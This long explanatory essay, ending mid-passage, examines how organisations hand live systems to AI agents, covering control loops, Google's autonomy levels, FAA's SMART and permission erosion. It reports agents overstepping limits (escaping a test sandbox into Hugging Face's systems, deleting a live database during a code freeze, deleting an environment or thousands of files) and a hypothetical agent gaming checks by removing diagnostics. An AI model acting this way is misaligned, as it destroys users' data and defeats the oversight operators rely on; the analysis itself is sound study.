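# Handing control of real systems to AI: the assumptions made and what happens when they fail

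## What it means to hand control of a system to a machine

Handing control of a system to a machine means letting software change the system's state without a person carrying out each change. Automatic brakes on airliners and programs that spread internet traffic across servers both work this way. Some organisations now give similar powers to AI agents, which are language models that pursue a task over many steps using tools such as command lines and software interfaces. Operational authority is the power to change the state of a live system, rather than advise someone who can.

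A large internet service runs in several data centres at once, and when one fails, a person or a machine has to send its users' requests to the others. Engineers call this draining the traffic. *Maelstrom*, by Veeraraghavan, Meza and colleagues, reports that Facebook's system of the same name could drain all user-facing traffic from any data centre in less than 40 minutes. The system is conventional automation, in which engineers write the procedures, an operator starts one during a disaster, and the software carries it out. Zonal autoshift, a feature of Amazon's cloud division, AWS, leaves less for people to do. The customer authorises Amazon in advance to move an application's traffic out of a failing Availability Zone (one or more data centres that Amazon keeps separate from the rest of the region). Telemetry then triggers each shift without further approval from the customer. Amazon's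 description of the trigger mentions no AI.

### The control loop

Both systems are feedback loops. The *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018), a guide to a method of safety analysis, shows the general form of such a loop as a controller and a controlled process. A controller is anything that reads the state of a system, decides what to do and acts on the system. It can be a person, a fixed program, a learned model or an AI agent.

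Suppose a service runs in Dublin, Frankfurt and Madrid, and a controller manages the traffic among them. The control loop begins with sensing, in which servers in each city report their error rates, response times and load. The controller uses these reports to build a process model, a picture of the system's current state that may be wrong or out of date. In this model, Dublin might be failing while Frankfurt and Madrid are healthy and have spare capacity. The controller then decides what to do, perhaps using a simple rule that orders a drain whenever errors at one site stay above some threshold for two minutes and the other sites have capacity.

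The controller then acts. At Facebook, it does this by changing the edge weight, a number that sets the fraction of requests each entry point to the network forwards to a given data centre. A weight of zero sends the requests elsewhere. The last step is feedback, new measurements that show what the action did. Maelstrom typically drains web traffic in stages, for instance five steps of 20 per cent with a wait after each. It adjusts the size of the steps and the length of the waits according to the health of the data centres receiving the load.

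Any part of this loop can fail, but the process model is especially important because a controller with a wrong model can issue a harmful command even when every component works as designed. Leveson and Thomas list four ways the model can become wrong: the reports are false, the controller misreads or ignores correct reports, the reports arrive late or never, or the designers provided no report of something the controller needed to know. One of their examples is the Mars Polar Lander, which used conventional software, not AI. The spacecraft had to shut off its descent engines at touchdown, but unfolding its landing legs produced false signals in the touchdown sensors. Engineers expected these signals, but the software requirements omitted them, and according to the handbook, the engines shut down 40 metres above the surface.

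Loops also stack. The drain system controls the load balancers, and an operator controls the drain system by starting it, watching it and stopping it if necessary. A handover usually moves people up a level in this hierarchy rather than removing them, and at that level they see less detail and have less time to act on what they see.

### Advising and acting

A program can read the same measurements and build the same process model as one that controls a system, yet have no authority to act. Papapanagiotou, Malesevic and colleagues describe both kinds at Google in *AI in SRE*, an account of how the company's reliability engineers use AI. AI Alert intercepts an alarm and spends about two minutes gathering logs, recent software changes and similar past incidents. It may suggest causes, but it is read-only. AI Operator, an agent, diagnoses the fault and selects a remedy. For critical operations,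 an engineer must approve the remedy before the agent carries it out. For minor incidents, the agent acts alone, waits to see whether the alarm clears, and starts a new investigation if it does not.

With AI Alert, a wrong diagnosis reaches the live system only through an engineer who could have rejected it. With AI Operator in a minor incident, the wrong diagnosis changes the system immediately, and the next measurements already reflect that change. DeBardeleben (2026) observes in *Accountability Asymmetry and Structural Trust in Autonomous AI Systems* that people easily miss this difference when they think of AI systems as chat interfaces, and that an agent that restarts a service or edits a job's configuration takes part in a control loop even if it looks conversational. An AI system's authority depends on its permissions, the set of actions its credentials allow, rather than on the product's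 name. An "assistant" with credentials to alter the edge weights has operational authority over the traffic.

Several arrangements fall between pure advice and unsupervised action, and organisations grade them as autonomy levels. Some designers aim for unsupervised action. *Autonomous Incident Resolution at Hyperscale* (Malik, 2026) presents an architecture for cloud networks in which several AI agents detect, diagnose and repair faults without human intervention.

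### Fixed programs, learned controllers and AI agents

How predictable a controller is depends a good deal on where its rule for choosing actions comes from. In a fixed program, engineers write the rule. The same inputs and stored state produce the same command, and a colleague can read the code before it runs and work out what it will do.

This holds only for situations that somebody thought about. In another case from Leveson and Thomas, a rental-car company in Washington state fitted its cars with an anti-theft device that disabled any car that moved while its engine was off. When customers took the cars on ferries and turned the engines off, the ferries' movement triggered the device, and the ferry system stood still until enough tow trucks arrived. The device used no AI and nothing had broken, but the device was outside its operating conditions, the range of situations for which its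 makers designed and tested it.

A learned controller gets its rule from training instead. In reinforcement learning, for example, a program tries actions, often in a simulator, and an algorithm adjusts it towards whatever earns a higher score. The finished controller can be as repeatable as a fixed program, but engineers can't read its rule. They learn how it behaves by running it on many cases, and they have to guess about the cases in between. This also complicates safety analysis. *RL-STPA* (2026), which adapts Leveson's method to reinforcement learning, has to reinterpret steps that map clearly onto the components of a traditional system.

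Sharma and Pursiainen (2026), in *Resilience Meets Autonomy*, expect the worst trouble in conditions unlike anything in the training data. They write that a system may then fail to act, fall back on brittle routines, repeat earlier responses or behave erratically. They base this on earlier literature, not on an experiment of their own. The ferries show that written rules also fail outside their operating conditions, but engineers find it harder to say in advance where those conditions end for a learned controller.

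An AI agent is harder still to predict, because it chooses its own sequence of actions. A fixed drain program might have two commands, one to begin a drain and one to end it. An agent with a command line can run any command its permissions allow, in any order, and may take different routes to the same goal on different days. This flexibility is also the reason to use an agent. In *Wild AI-related reliability incidents are coming*, the engineer Lorin Hochstein cites Ashby's law, the principle from cybernetics that the more states a controller has to handle, the more complex it must be. He worries that a more complex controller is harder for people to reason about, and that they discover this when the system is already in trouble.

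Hochstein cites a July 2026 incident in which agents under evaluation at OpenAI escaped their test environment and broke into the production infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while looking for solutions to the benchmark they were working on. He is struck that the agents pursued their goal by means no reasonable colleague would have used, and he expects more capable models to become harder to reason about. The incident supports the first point better than the second. OpenAI had instructed the system to pursue advanced exploitation and had reduced its refusals, as DeBardeleben notes, so the test is weak evidence of how often an agent with an ordinary maintenance job would do anything similar.

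Real deployments often mix these types. At Google, an agent may propose to drain a group of servers, but a separate control layer uses fixed rules to check the available capacity before the drain starts.

### Four kinds of unsafe control action

Leveson's method, System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), treats accidents as failures of control, with broken parts as only one possible cause. Analysts first name the losses they want to prevent and the hazardous states that could lead to them. They then diagram the controllers and their feedback, ask how each command could become unsafe, and look for what could cause that. A controller may be of any type; *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025) counts people, teams, computer programs and language-model agents as controllers.

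Whether a command is unsafe depends on the context, since engineers designing the system would leave out any command that was always unsafe. In an example from Papapanagiotou and colleagues, draining a group of servers may carry little risk on a normal day but a high risk during a regional peak. Taking context into account, Leveson and Thomas distinguish four kinds of unsafe control action and maintain that there are no others.

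The controller may fail to issue a command when the system needs one. For example, if Dublin loses its network connection, the controller might not move the traffic elsewhere, perhaps because Dublin's reports have stopped and the program is using the last healthy reading in their place.

The controller may also give a harmful command. For example, it might drain a healthy Dublin at the evening peak because of one faulty sensor, and overload the other two cities. A drain that is right in principle but wrong in amount or direction also counts as a harmful command, such as one that sends everything to Madrid when only Frankfurt has room.

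A correct command can also be given at the wrong time or in the wrong order. Veeraraghavan and colleagues recorded a case during one of Facebook's own tests in which web traffic returned to a data centre at minute 55, before a backend service it depended on was restored. Errors rose in proportion to the traffic and stopped only when an operator restored the service at minute 375. The written procedure did not include the dependency because nobody had known about it, and the engineers added it afterwards.

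In the fourth kind, the controller stops an action too soon or continues it too long. Suppose it ends the drain as soon as Dublin's error count reaches zero. That will happen almost at once, because Dublin no longer has any users to produce errors, and the controller will send users back while the fault is still there. If it continues the drain for days after the repair, Frankfurt and Madrid keep carrying the extra load and have less spare capacity for the next failure. This kind applies only to actions that last. Where a controller has separate commands to start and end a drain, the same mistakes count as timing errors.

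A correct command can also fail on its way to the equipment, and STPA examines that path separately. STPA is a worst-case analysis, so it lists what could go wrong but doesn't estimate how often it would happen.

### Four assumptions behind a handover

An organisation that lets a controller act on its own usually relies on four assumptions, whether or not anyone has written them down:

1. The system keeps to its task.
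2. It behaves in operation as it did in tests.
3. A person will catch its errors.
4. A failure stays local.

A fixed program with two commands may have a badly specified task, but it can hardly do anything outside that task. An agent has more options. DeBardeleben imagines an agent assigned to rescue a failing physics simulation. It could get the run to finish by loosening a numerical tolerance or removing the diagnostic that shows the problem. Either change would meet the immediate goal while hiding what the scientists need to know. Similarly, an agent told to clear an alarm about Dublin could raise the alarm's threshold.

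Companies that automate traffic work hard to justify the assumption about tests. Zonal autoshift requires practice runs, about one a week for each resource, according to AWS's *How zonal autoshift and practice runs work*. It also assumes that spare capacity is already running. In an AWS example, a customer who needs six server instances keeps nine across three zones. Facebook ran several drain tests a week on live traffic, at peak and off-peak hours. The first ones took more than ten hours and were interrupted many times. Such tests come close to a real failure, but they empty a data centre that is still working, whereas a flood or a severed cable may also cut off the measurements the controller depends on.

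If a step takes unusually long compared with earlier runs, Maelstrom alerts an operator and holds the later steps until that person intervenes, which Veeraraghavan and colleagues say happened once in several dozen tests. Hochstein fears that AI agents on call will instead try to repair a fault that is beyond them, make it worse, and only then bring in people, who will have to untangle the original fault and the agents' changes together. He presents this as a forecast, not as something that has already happened.

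Facebook's engineers explicitly assume that failures are local, saying that draining works because a disaster affects only a fraction of the infrastructure. How safe this assumption is depends on coupling, which is central to the sociologist Charles Perrow's theory of accidents. Parts are tightly coupled when there is so little slack or delay between them that a fault in one reaches the next before anyone can intervene. Frankfurt and Madrid are tightly coupled to Dublin if they run near full capacity, because Dublin's traffic can overload them within moments of arriving.

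## How organisations come to hand over control

Organisations rarely hand a live system to software in one step. The software usually begins by advising the people who run the system, then carries out changes that a person has approved, and eventually makes some changes without approval. Organisations extend its control because it reacts faster than an on-call engineer and costs less. Trained staff may also be scarce, or the work may have grown beyond what people can review. Some organisations test the software and make a formal decision before each step. Others give it more authority without a formal decision, as when someone switches off an approval prompt that has become annoying.

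### Cooling Google's data centres

In 2016, Google and its AI laboratory DeepMind built a machine-learning system that recommended settings for the cooling equipment in Google's data centres. Managers decided whether to follow the recommendations, and the cooling systems used around 40 per cent less energy, according to MIT Technology Review's *Google just gave control over data center cooling to an AI* (2018). In 2018, the companies let the system control the cooling directly, according to DeepMind's *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control*.

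In the direct version, as ITWeb describes it, the system takes readings from thousands of sensors every five minutes, or 288 times a day. Neural networks predict how different combinations of actions would affect future energy use, and the system picks the combination that uses the least energy within a set of safety constraints. The data centre's local control system then checks the actions.

The idea of removing the approval step came from the operators, whose judgement served as the safeguard. In a passage that ITOps Times quotes, the DeepMind team writes that operators had learned from the recommendations, for instance to spread the cooling load across more equipment, but that carrying them out took too much effort and supervision. The operators asked whether they could get similar savings without the manual work.

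MIT Technology Review wrote that the algorithm was managing the cooling "all by itself", while DeepMind said it remained under the operators' expert supervision. Both descriptions are fair, because nobody approved individual actions any more but operators still watched the system as a whole. The system also had eight safety mechanisms, including automatic failover. Cooling was a fairly forgiving task to automate first, because the goal was measurable and the controller needed to act only every few minutes.

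DeepMind later tried the approach outside Google. *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo et al., 2022) reports live experiments with Trane Technologies, a supplier of building management systems, at two commercial facilities. Energy use fell by about 9 per cent at one and 13 per cent at the other.

### Google's five autonomy levels

Google has since set out a path for handing control to the AI agents that help run its online services. Papapanagiotou and colleagues divide incident response into five functions and grade a system by how many of them software performs.

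| Level | Monitoring | Investigation | Approval | Carrying out the change | Directing a response of many steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L0, manual | Software | Person | Person | Person | Person |
| L1, assisted | Software | Software | Person | Person | Person |
| L2, partial autonomy | Software | Software | Person | Software | Person |
| L3, high autonomy | Software | Software | Software | Software | Person |
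| L4, full autonomy | Software | Software | Software | Software | Software |

Suppose the service in Dublin starts returning errors. An L1 system might tell the on-call engineer that a recent software release is the likely cause and suggest a drain, which the engineer would carry out. At L2, the agent prepares the drain and waits for the engineer to approve it. At L3, it drains Dublin without approval, but only for types of incident that engineers have defined in advance. An L4 agent could also handle an incident that no written procedure covers. It would try another remedy if its first one failed, undo a step that made things worse, and continue until the service recovered.

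The requirements for promotion become stricter at each level. Reaching L1 often requires only that the tools exist and engineers use them. L2 requires confidence that the system proposes correct actions, and a safe way to carry them out. Papapanagiotou and colleagues call the move to L3 a critical step because no person will check the action in real time. To reach L3, the agent must show high precision and reliability, with stronger proof required for riskier actions. For L4, it must also be able to manage a complex incident from beginning to end.

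Before an agent gets L3 or L4 authority, it needs a sustained and statistically significant record of success on what Google calls Golden data, which are past incidents for which human experts have verified the right remedy. An agent that recommends "rollback" gets no credit unless it names the exact program and version. The paper gives no pass mark, so an outsider can't tell how good an agent must be before it acts alone.

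Google has also made it easy to produce Golden data. When an engineer declares an incident mitigated, software suggests what the remedy was, and the engineer accepts, changes or rejects the suggestion. This saves tedious work, but a tired engineer may accept a suggestion that is slightly wrong, and the error would then become part of the standard for judging later agents.

The paper describes L2 as either what happens when a safety check fails or a short-lived stage that helps people to trust the safeguards. Google therefore doesn't intend human approval to be permanent for routine incidents. An organisation that adopts a scale like this has largely decided to give AI more control over time, and at each promotion it decides when to take the next step and for which tasks. The scale also allows control to return to people, since a separate gateway can send an L3 request to a person for approval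 if the risk looks unusually high.

### The pressure to move up

Google's main argument for autonomous agents is the volume of work. Papapanagiotou and colleagues expect AI coding tools to increase the number of code changes fourfold, and write that line-by-line review can't keep up with a rise of four to ten times. Reviewers would tire and approve changes without really reading them. With more changes, more faults could also reach the live service, and Google wants to hold operating costs steady. Papapanagiotou and colleagues conclude that agents have to repair some faults themselves.

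The fourfold rise is a target and a projection, not a measurement. In a shorter post, Stevan Malesevic and Christopher Heiser, who co-wrote the paper, claim that AI already lets developers deliver "orders of magnitude more code", which would mean at least a hundredfold increase, but they offer no data. It is also unclear how many more incidents the extra code would cause, since that depends on how good the code is and how well Google tests it.

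Still, the argument shows how one handover can create pressure for another. If AI writes much more code, people can't review it all, so other AI systems help. Faults that get through reach the live service faster than engineers can deal with them, so agents take over some repairs. Returning to the last working version, the usual remedy, also gets harder, because when dozens of changes have followed a faulty one, going back may remove security fixes too. Papapanagiotou and colleagues therefore want AI to write and deploy targeted repairs.

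A company could relieve the same pressure by releasing fewer changes. The paper treats the higher volume as something operations must absorb, although engineering organisations have set themselves the goal of quadrupling it.

Google does put some limits on the use of agents. Its shorter post says that conventional automation that already works need not be replaced with AI, that agents need a manual or automated backup, and that continuity plans must allow for AI failures. A fixed program that reliably drains traffic could therefore stay as it is.

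### What Google's results measure

Google reports two improvements in mean time to mitigate, the average time responders take to stop or limit the harm from an incident. The first, a 10 per cent reduction, came from Incident Hypothesis, a tool that gives the engineer one likely cause and suggests how to check it. Google compared responses with and without the tool, so the claim that the tool caused the improvement has reasonable support.

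Investigation Dashboards, which gather the relevant measurements, similar past incidents and written instructions in one place, cut the time by roughly 44 per cent. That figure covers only incidents the dashboards support, and the paper describes no comparable experiment behind it. Teams may have built dashboards first for the faults they understood best, which may have been easier to fix anyway.

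Both tools help a person who remains in charge. The paper gives no similar figure for AI Operator, the agent that can act by itself. It says AI Operator has run successfully across thousands of incidents, but not how many it resolved, how often it chose the wrong remedy, or whether it was faster than an engineer. In one of the paper's examples, the agent misdiagnoses a fault and fails to fix it, and another model then criticises its reasoning and files a plan for improving it.

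The measured benefits come from better advice, so they don't directly support L3, which lets the agent act. The argument for L3 is based mostly on cost and the expected volume of work. Google's own engineers also chose the measures and reported the results.

Google currently limits AI Operator's authority to L3 for minor incidents and L2 for critical operations. At this stage, it wants agents to handle routine problems such as a local capacity shortage or a known type of temporary task failure. If AI Operator can't find the cause, or the situation falls outside its safe limits, it passes the incident to an engineer along with a record of its investigation.

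AI Operator would gain authority without moving up a level if Google counted more incidents as minor. The line between L3 and L4 is also blurred in practice, because AI Operator already looks for another remedy when its first one fails, which the paper lists as a feature of L4.

### SMART and American air traffic

An AI system can spread across a country while its formal authority stays the same. In September 2026, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which runs air traffic control in the United States, introduced SMART, a tool that uses AI to predict traffic and possible conflicts from about 200 streams of data, including weather, flight paths and controller staffing. The FAA's *Strategic Management of Airspace, Routes, and Trajectories (SMART)* describes it as a planning layer that works alongside existing systems.

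A SMART prediction passes through several people before it can affect an aircraft. *FAA Expands AI-Assisted Traffic Management Nationwide* (Ryan, 2026) explains that FAA specialists in Washington analyse the data and send scheduling recommendations to a command centre in Virginia. The command centre passes them to individual air traffic facilities, where local managers decide whether to use them. Controllers remain responsible for keeping aircraft apart. The FAA says in MeriTalk's *FAA Rolls Out AI-Enabled Air Traffic Control Tool at DC Airports* that nobody can use SMART to take over an aircraft. SMART would be at about L1 on Google's scale.

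SMART is meant to reduce delays and fuel use. Staffing is also part of the background, as the FAA is thousands of certified controllers short, according to NPR's *Aviation regulators turn to AI to help manage the nation's airspace* (2026). In the same report, Dave Riley, a retired controller, doubts that SMART will do much about the shortage. The controllers' union said it had taken no part in designing, testing or introducing the tool.

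SMART began at three airports around Washington on 21 September. At the launch, Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy promised a slow rollout and said travellers might not notice a difference by Christmas, according to FedScoop's *FAA unveils AI aviation data tool in Washington airspace*. On 9 October, more than two dozen lawmakers wrote to Duffy and the head of the FAA to ask for a pause. They said they had seen no safety evaluation, and that several sources had told them frontline staff learned of the launch only days ahead or not at all (Office of Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, 2026). Duffy replied that SMART was essentially "dumb AI" and that controllers would always control the airspace (Shepardson, *Lawmakers ask FAA to pause use of new AI tool*).

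On 10 November, the FAA announced that it was extending SMART to all 22 centres managing high-altitude and long-distance traffic. Lawmakers had asked about a planned 90-day evaluation, but the expansion came 50 days after the launch, so the evaluation had 40 days left if it began on launch day. *Lawmakers Question FAA's Nationwide AI Rollout* (Ryan, 2026) reports that 24 House Democrats say they have received no substantive information proving that the FAA properly validated the system before expanding it. They also ask what would keep air traffic control running if SMART failed, and raise reports of possible retaliation against employees who questioned the pace of the rollout. A nationwide ground stop occurred three days after the expansion, but the FAA ruled out SMART as a cause.

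As evidence of success, the FAA cites 180 flights that SMART had helped to reroute by 10 November, saving an average of 10 minutes and nearly 80 gallons of fuel per flight. That is fewer than four flights a day, and savings on those flights don't show whether others lost time.

The tool makes few enough suggestions that local managers can consider each one on its merits. The FAA plans to go beyond rescheduling flights after bad weather and coordinate schedules and routes more widely. If the tool eventually sends out hundreds of suggestions a day, managers will still have the right to refuse them but will have much less time to consider each one.

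### How authority grows without a decision

*The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), by the sociologist Diane Vaughan, describes how an organisation's standards can shift, using the case of the space shuttle that broke apart shortly after launch in 1986. On earlier flights, hot gas had damaged the rubber seals in the joints of the booster rockets, damage that the design did not allow for. Engineers and managers examined it, found reasons to consider it an acceptable risk, and flew again. Each safe return made further damage easier to accept. Vaughan called this the normalisation of deviance. In her account, people largely followed the organisation's rules while their idea of what was normal gradually changed.

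An AI agent could gain permission to drain traffic in a similar way. Company policy might require an engineer to approve every drain. One night, an engineer dealing with three incidents at once lets the agent drain Dublin without asking first. The drain works, and nobody removes the permission. Another team copies the setting for Madrid. A year later, new engineers assume that this is the policy, although nobody decided that it should be. The agent's good record may come entirely from quiet nights, so it is little evidence of how the agent would handle a drain at the evening peak.

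Data from Claude Code, Anthropic's AI agent for writing and running software, show users giving up approvals in a similar way. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports on Anthropic's analysis of millions of interactions. New users let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20 per cent of sessions, while users with roughly 750 sessions behind them did so in more than 40 per cent. Some of this difference may arise because people who don't trust the tool are likely to stop using it long before their 750th session.

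Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 per cent of work steps compared with 5 per cent for new users. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each action to letting the agent work and stepping in when something goes wrong. This is sensible if the user notices the problem in time and can still undo the action, which may not be possible if the agent has deleted a database.

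The longest stretches of unsupervised work also grew. Between October 2025 and January 2026, the length that only one work step in a thousand exceeds (the 99.9th percentile) rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes. The median stayed at about 45 seconds. Anthropic notes that the rise was steady, without the jumps one would expect if each new model had caused it, and suggests that growing trust and more ambitious tasks contributed.

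Later figures show that relaxing the controls has become common. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97 per cent of permission prompts. Most of the prompts probably concern harmless commands, so a high rate isn't alarming in itself, but Anthropic suspects that many people approve by reflex. The same users reject 39 per cent of the plans Claude Code presents, which suggests they examine a whole plan more closely than a single command.

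A quarter of interactive sessions start in a mode that bypasses the approval prompts. By June 2026, about half of active command-line users had written a rule that approves certain commands in advance, and the share was rising by about five percentage points every five weeks. Some of these rules are much broader than they look. For example, a rule that lets the agent run any Python program comes close, in practice, to letting it run anything.

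In August 2026, Anthropic made auto mode the default for new sessions on several of its plans. In this mode, an automated check replaces the user's approval of individual actions. In October, the company announced that most of its other Claude apps would follow. One customer, the payroll company Gusto, had already adopted auto mode because constant approval prompts were pushing its engineers to bypass the checks entirely. Auto mode may well be an improvement for a company whose engineers would otherwise work without any check, even though the automated one is imperfect.

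Anthropic deliberately made auto mode the default after testing it, although it also sells the product and published the results itself. Its customers may not have made any decision. They get a notice, and anyone who has set a different default keeps it, but a team that never thought about the setting could find that its agents no longer wait for a person's approval.

These figures describe software development, so they don't show how power-station operators behave. Anthropic still recommends that people personally review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure. But the same engineers often write software and run the services that depend on it, so a habit from one job could easily carry over to the other.

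### Outside rules

Governments have begun to advise on these decisions, and in the European Union some of the rules will be binding. CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025) covers operational technology, the hardware and software that monitor and control physical equipment. Nine agencies from seven countries wrote it, led by the American and Australian cyber-security authorities. They ask owners of critical infrastructure to understand the risks of AI, assess whether they have a good case for using it in a particular plant, set up governance and testing, and build in human oversight and ways to fail safely.

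Whether to use AI at all is a particularly relevant question for a handover. The agencies warn that AI usually makes the whole system more complex, that a model can become less accurate when the production process changes, and that operators who rely on AI may lose the skills to run equipment manually.

According to the guidance, the AI used near physical equipment is usually a predictive model that detects faults, forecasts maintenance or advises operators. Language models are more common on office networks, where they may work on data exported from the plant. Some small industrial controllers use trained models to balance loads or keep equipment in a known safe state, so AI already has some direct control.

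The agencies "encourage" owners and operators to apply the principles, so the guidance is not binding. The joint guidance on agentic AI that government agencies issued in May 2026 is also advisory. A regulator or a court could still treat such documents as evidence of good practice, and a company could make them binding on a supplier by writing them into a contract.

The EU's AI Act classes an AI system as high-risk if its maker intends it as a safety component in running critical digital infrastructure or road traffic, or in supplying water, gas, heating or electricity. Makers of high-risk systems will have to manage risks, keep technical records and design the systems so that people can oversee them. Organisations that use them will have to assign competent people to that oversight and monitor how the systems operate. The EU planned to apply these duties from August 2026 but has postponed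 them to December 2027.

The words "safety component" leave some handovers outside these duties. The Act clearly covers an AI system that monitors water pressure to prevent an accident, but it probably doesn't cover an agent that restarts a slow web service, unless the agent's failure would endanger people or property. For the infrastructure systems it covers, the Act requires that the people in charge be able to understand the system's limits, override it and stop it. It doesn't require a person to approve every action, so an operator could meet these requirements with an agent that acts alone.

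## Permissions and instructions: will the system keep to its task?

When nobody approves an agent's individual actions, the main things keeping it to its task are the instructions people give it and the permissions attached to its credentials. An instruction is text that the model takes into account when choosing an action, and the model can misread or disregard it. A permission is a rule in other software, usually an access system that checks each request and refuses any that the rule doesn't allow. An agent can't get past a refusal by misunderstanding it, but it may find a flaw in the access system or another route to the same result.

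Neither permissions nor instructions fully capture what a person meant. Suppose an engineer tells an agent to clear a disk-space alarm in Dublin, and its credentials let it delete files anywhere in the company's storage. She wants it to remove old temporary files. Deleting the customers' backups would also clear the alarm without violating her written instruction or the agent's permissions. A colleague would know that the backups matter, but the agent will have that information only if it comes from its training, its instructions or something it reads during the task.

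Some agents can change their own instructions. In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) set up six agents using OpenClaw, an open-source framework that connects a language model to email, chat and a command line. OpenClaw keeps an agent's operating instructions in text files that the agent can edit, so a rule in those files can guide the agent but can't force it to comply.

### Inherited credentials

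The simplest way to give an agent access to a system is to run it under its user's account. When an engineer logs in, the access system assigns her a role, which is a named set of permissions. She then starts the agent from her own command line, and every command it issues runs under her role. The access system treats each command as a valid request from an authorised engineer and can't detect that a model wrote it.

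An employee's permissions cover everything her job might require, including in emergencies. She may have permission to delete a live database because she has to do it once every two years, and her judgement keeps her from doing it the rest of the time. An AI agent given her permissions can also delete the database, though its task may require only one log file. The alternative is what security engineers call least privilege, which means giving each program only the permissions its task requires.

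When an agent acts with borrowed credentials, anyone who can talk to it can also gain access through it. In the experiment by Shapira and colleagues, agents carried out most of the requests they received from people who weren't their owners, and one used its mailbox access to give a list of 124 email records to someone who had no such access. In computer security, a program that uses its authority on behalf of someone who lacks it has long been called a confused deputy.

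When an AI agent acts with a user's permissions, its speed makes mistakes harder to stop. TechRadar's *'I broke something'* describes a developer who told an AI coding agent to work on copies of his files and leave the originals alone. Some folders in the test area were pointers to the originals. While cleaning up, the agent followed the pointers and deleted 48,218 live files in less than two minutes. It apparently tried to obey the instruction but had a wrong process model, and the developer's permissions gave it access to the originals as well as the copies. The evidence is weak because the story comes from a Reddit post that has since disappeared.

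### The Cost Explorer interruption

The best-known dispute about inherited permissions concerns an outage of Cost Explorer, which shows AWS customers their cloud spending. The service failed in mid-December 2025 in one of Amazon's two regions in mainland China. The Financial Times reported in February 2026 that Kiro, Amazon's own AI coding agent, had played a part, and Amazon publicly rejected the report.

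Four people familiar with the matter told the newspaper that the interruption lasted 13 hours and began after engineers allowed Kiro to make certain changes. According to The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system*, which summarises the newspaper's report, the agent concluded that the best course was to "delete and recreate the environment". Amazon treated its AI tools as an extension of the operator and gave them the operator's permissions. A second person normally had to approve such changes, but in this case nobody did.

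The newspaper's sources also described another incident involving a different Amazon tool, Q Developer. A senior AWS employee said that engineers had let the AI agent resolve an issue without intervention, and called the outages small but "entirely foreseeable".

Amazon replied that the cause was user error, "specifically misconfigured access controls", not AI. It called the event extremely limited. The interruption affected one service in one of 39 regions, did not affect computing, storage or databases, and prompted no customer inquiries. Amazon told the Financial Times that the engineer had broader permissions than expected. It added that Kiro asks for authorisation before every action unless the user changes that setting, and called the involvement of AI tools a coincidence.

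Amazon said it was "entirely false" that the second incident had affected AWS. A spokesperson later told GeekWire that the event had taken place, but elsewhere in Amazon.

Afterwards, Amazon made peer review mandatory for access to production systems and trained its staff.

In both accounts, the interruption involved an AI tool and a role with too many permissions, and it affected few customers. The AI's part in causing it remains in dispute. Amazon's public reply neither confirms nor denies that Kiro chose to delete the environment, and it doesn't explain what happened to the authorisation request. Either someone had configured Kiro to act without asking, which would fit the senior employee's description, or someone approved the deletion.

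### The role, the choice or both

If the Financial Times reported the sequence of events correctly, we can change one element at a time and ask whether the outage would still have happened.

The outage happened only because Kiro had a wide role and chose to delete the environment. With a narrower role, Kiro would have reached the same conclusion and sent the same command, but the access system would have refused it. The environment would have survived, even if the original problem remained. If Kiro had used its wide role differently, for example to correct the one faulty setting, customers would probably have noticed nothing. A second engineer might also have stopped the deletion, because reviewers tend to notice a command to delete a live system, though they sometimes miss things.

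Amazon's own account supports a similar conclusion. It attributes the interruption to "misconfigured access controls", which explains why the damaging command succeeded but not why it was issued. A role only permits actions, so a misconfigured role can't interrupt a service until someone or something uses it.

Amazon's better argument is that the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or with manual work. That is true, but people and agents may not choose to delete an environment equally often. Deleting an environment and rebuilding it from a written description is a normal remedy in testing, where nobody depends on it in the meantime. An engineer who works on Cost Explorer knows that customers are using it, whereas an agent has to find this out and give it enough weight. Amazon says it has seen no evidence that mistakes are more common with AI tools. Checking this would require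 comparing the share of changes that were harmful for people and for agents, but Amazon has published neither the number of harmful changes nor the total number of changes for either group.

### How people assign responsibility afterwards

When an outage has two necessary conditions, each party can call the one that suits it the cause. Amazon blamed the role, which makes the outage an ordinary human mistake, while headline writers blamed the tool, Kiro. Amazon sells Kiro to other companies, as GeekWire notes, so it has a commercial reason to prefer its explanation. The anonymous employees may have had motives of their own, and nobody outside the company can examine the internal review.

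The Decoder argues that the new safeguards cast doubt on the claim of simple user error. That inference is weak, because companies often introduce peer review after purely human mistakes. The safeguards do show that Amazon saw more to fix than one engineer's carelessness, because the rule requiring a second person to review every change to production applies to the whole organisation.

In this case, Amazon made the tool, employed the engineer and ran the access system, so "user error" only moved the blame within the company. The label would matter more to an outside customer, because Amazon's statement says that users have to configure which actions Kiro can take. By that reasoning, a customer would be responsible if their agent deleted something.

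An incident record can present a disputed cause as settled. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1442* (2026) uses "reportedly" and "allegedly" throughout its description of the Cost Explorer incident and includes Amazon's denial. But an automatic classifier entered "AI" in the field for the main cause, so anyone who counts AI-caused incidents from that field will include this one without seeing the dispute.

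A month later, Amazon had a similar argument over outages of its shopping site. Fortune (2026) reported that internal documents originally listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" as a factor in a trend of incidents, but according to CNBC, someone deleted the reference before the meeting about the incidents. Amazon says that only one of the incidents involved an AI tool and that none involved AI-written code. In that incident, an engineer followed inaccurate advice that the tool had drawn from an outdated internal wiki.

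Amazon still describes the cause as unrelated to AI, on the grounds that its systems let a user's error spread too far. The tool had no authority to act, and the engineer could have rejected its advice. But the engineer followed bad advice from an AI tool, so it's hard to see how the cause could be unrelated to AI. Amazon appears to count only the last person who acted and the systems that failed to contain the result as causes, and investigators who did the same could never find that an advisory tool had caused an incident.

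### Replit and a Swedish television series

A clearer case, from July 2025, involved Replit, which sells an AI agent that writes and runs software for its users. Jason Lemkin, an investor and founder of the software community SaaStr, was using the agent to build an application and had declared a code freeze, meaning that it should make no further changes without his permission. The agent still deleted the live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives and almost as many companies.

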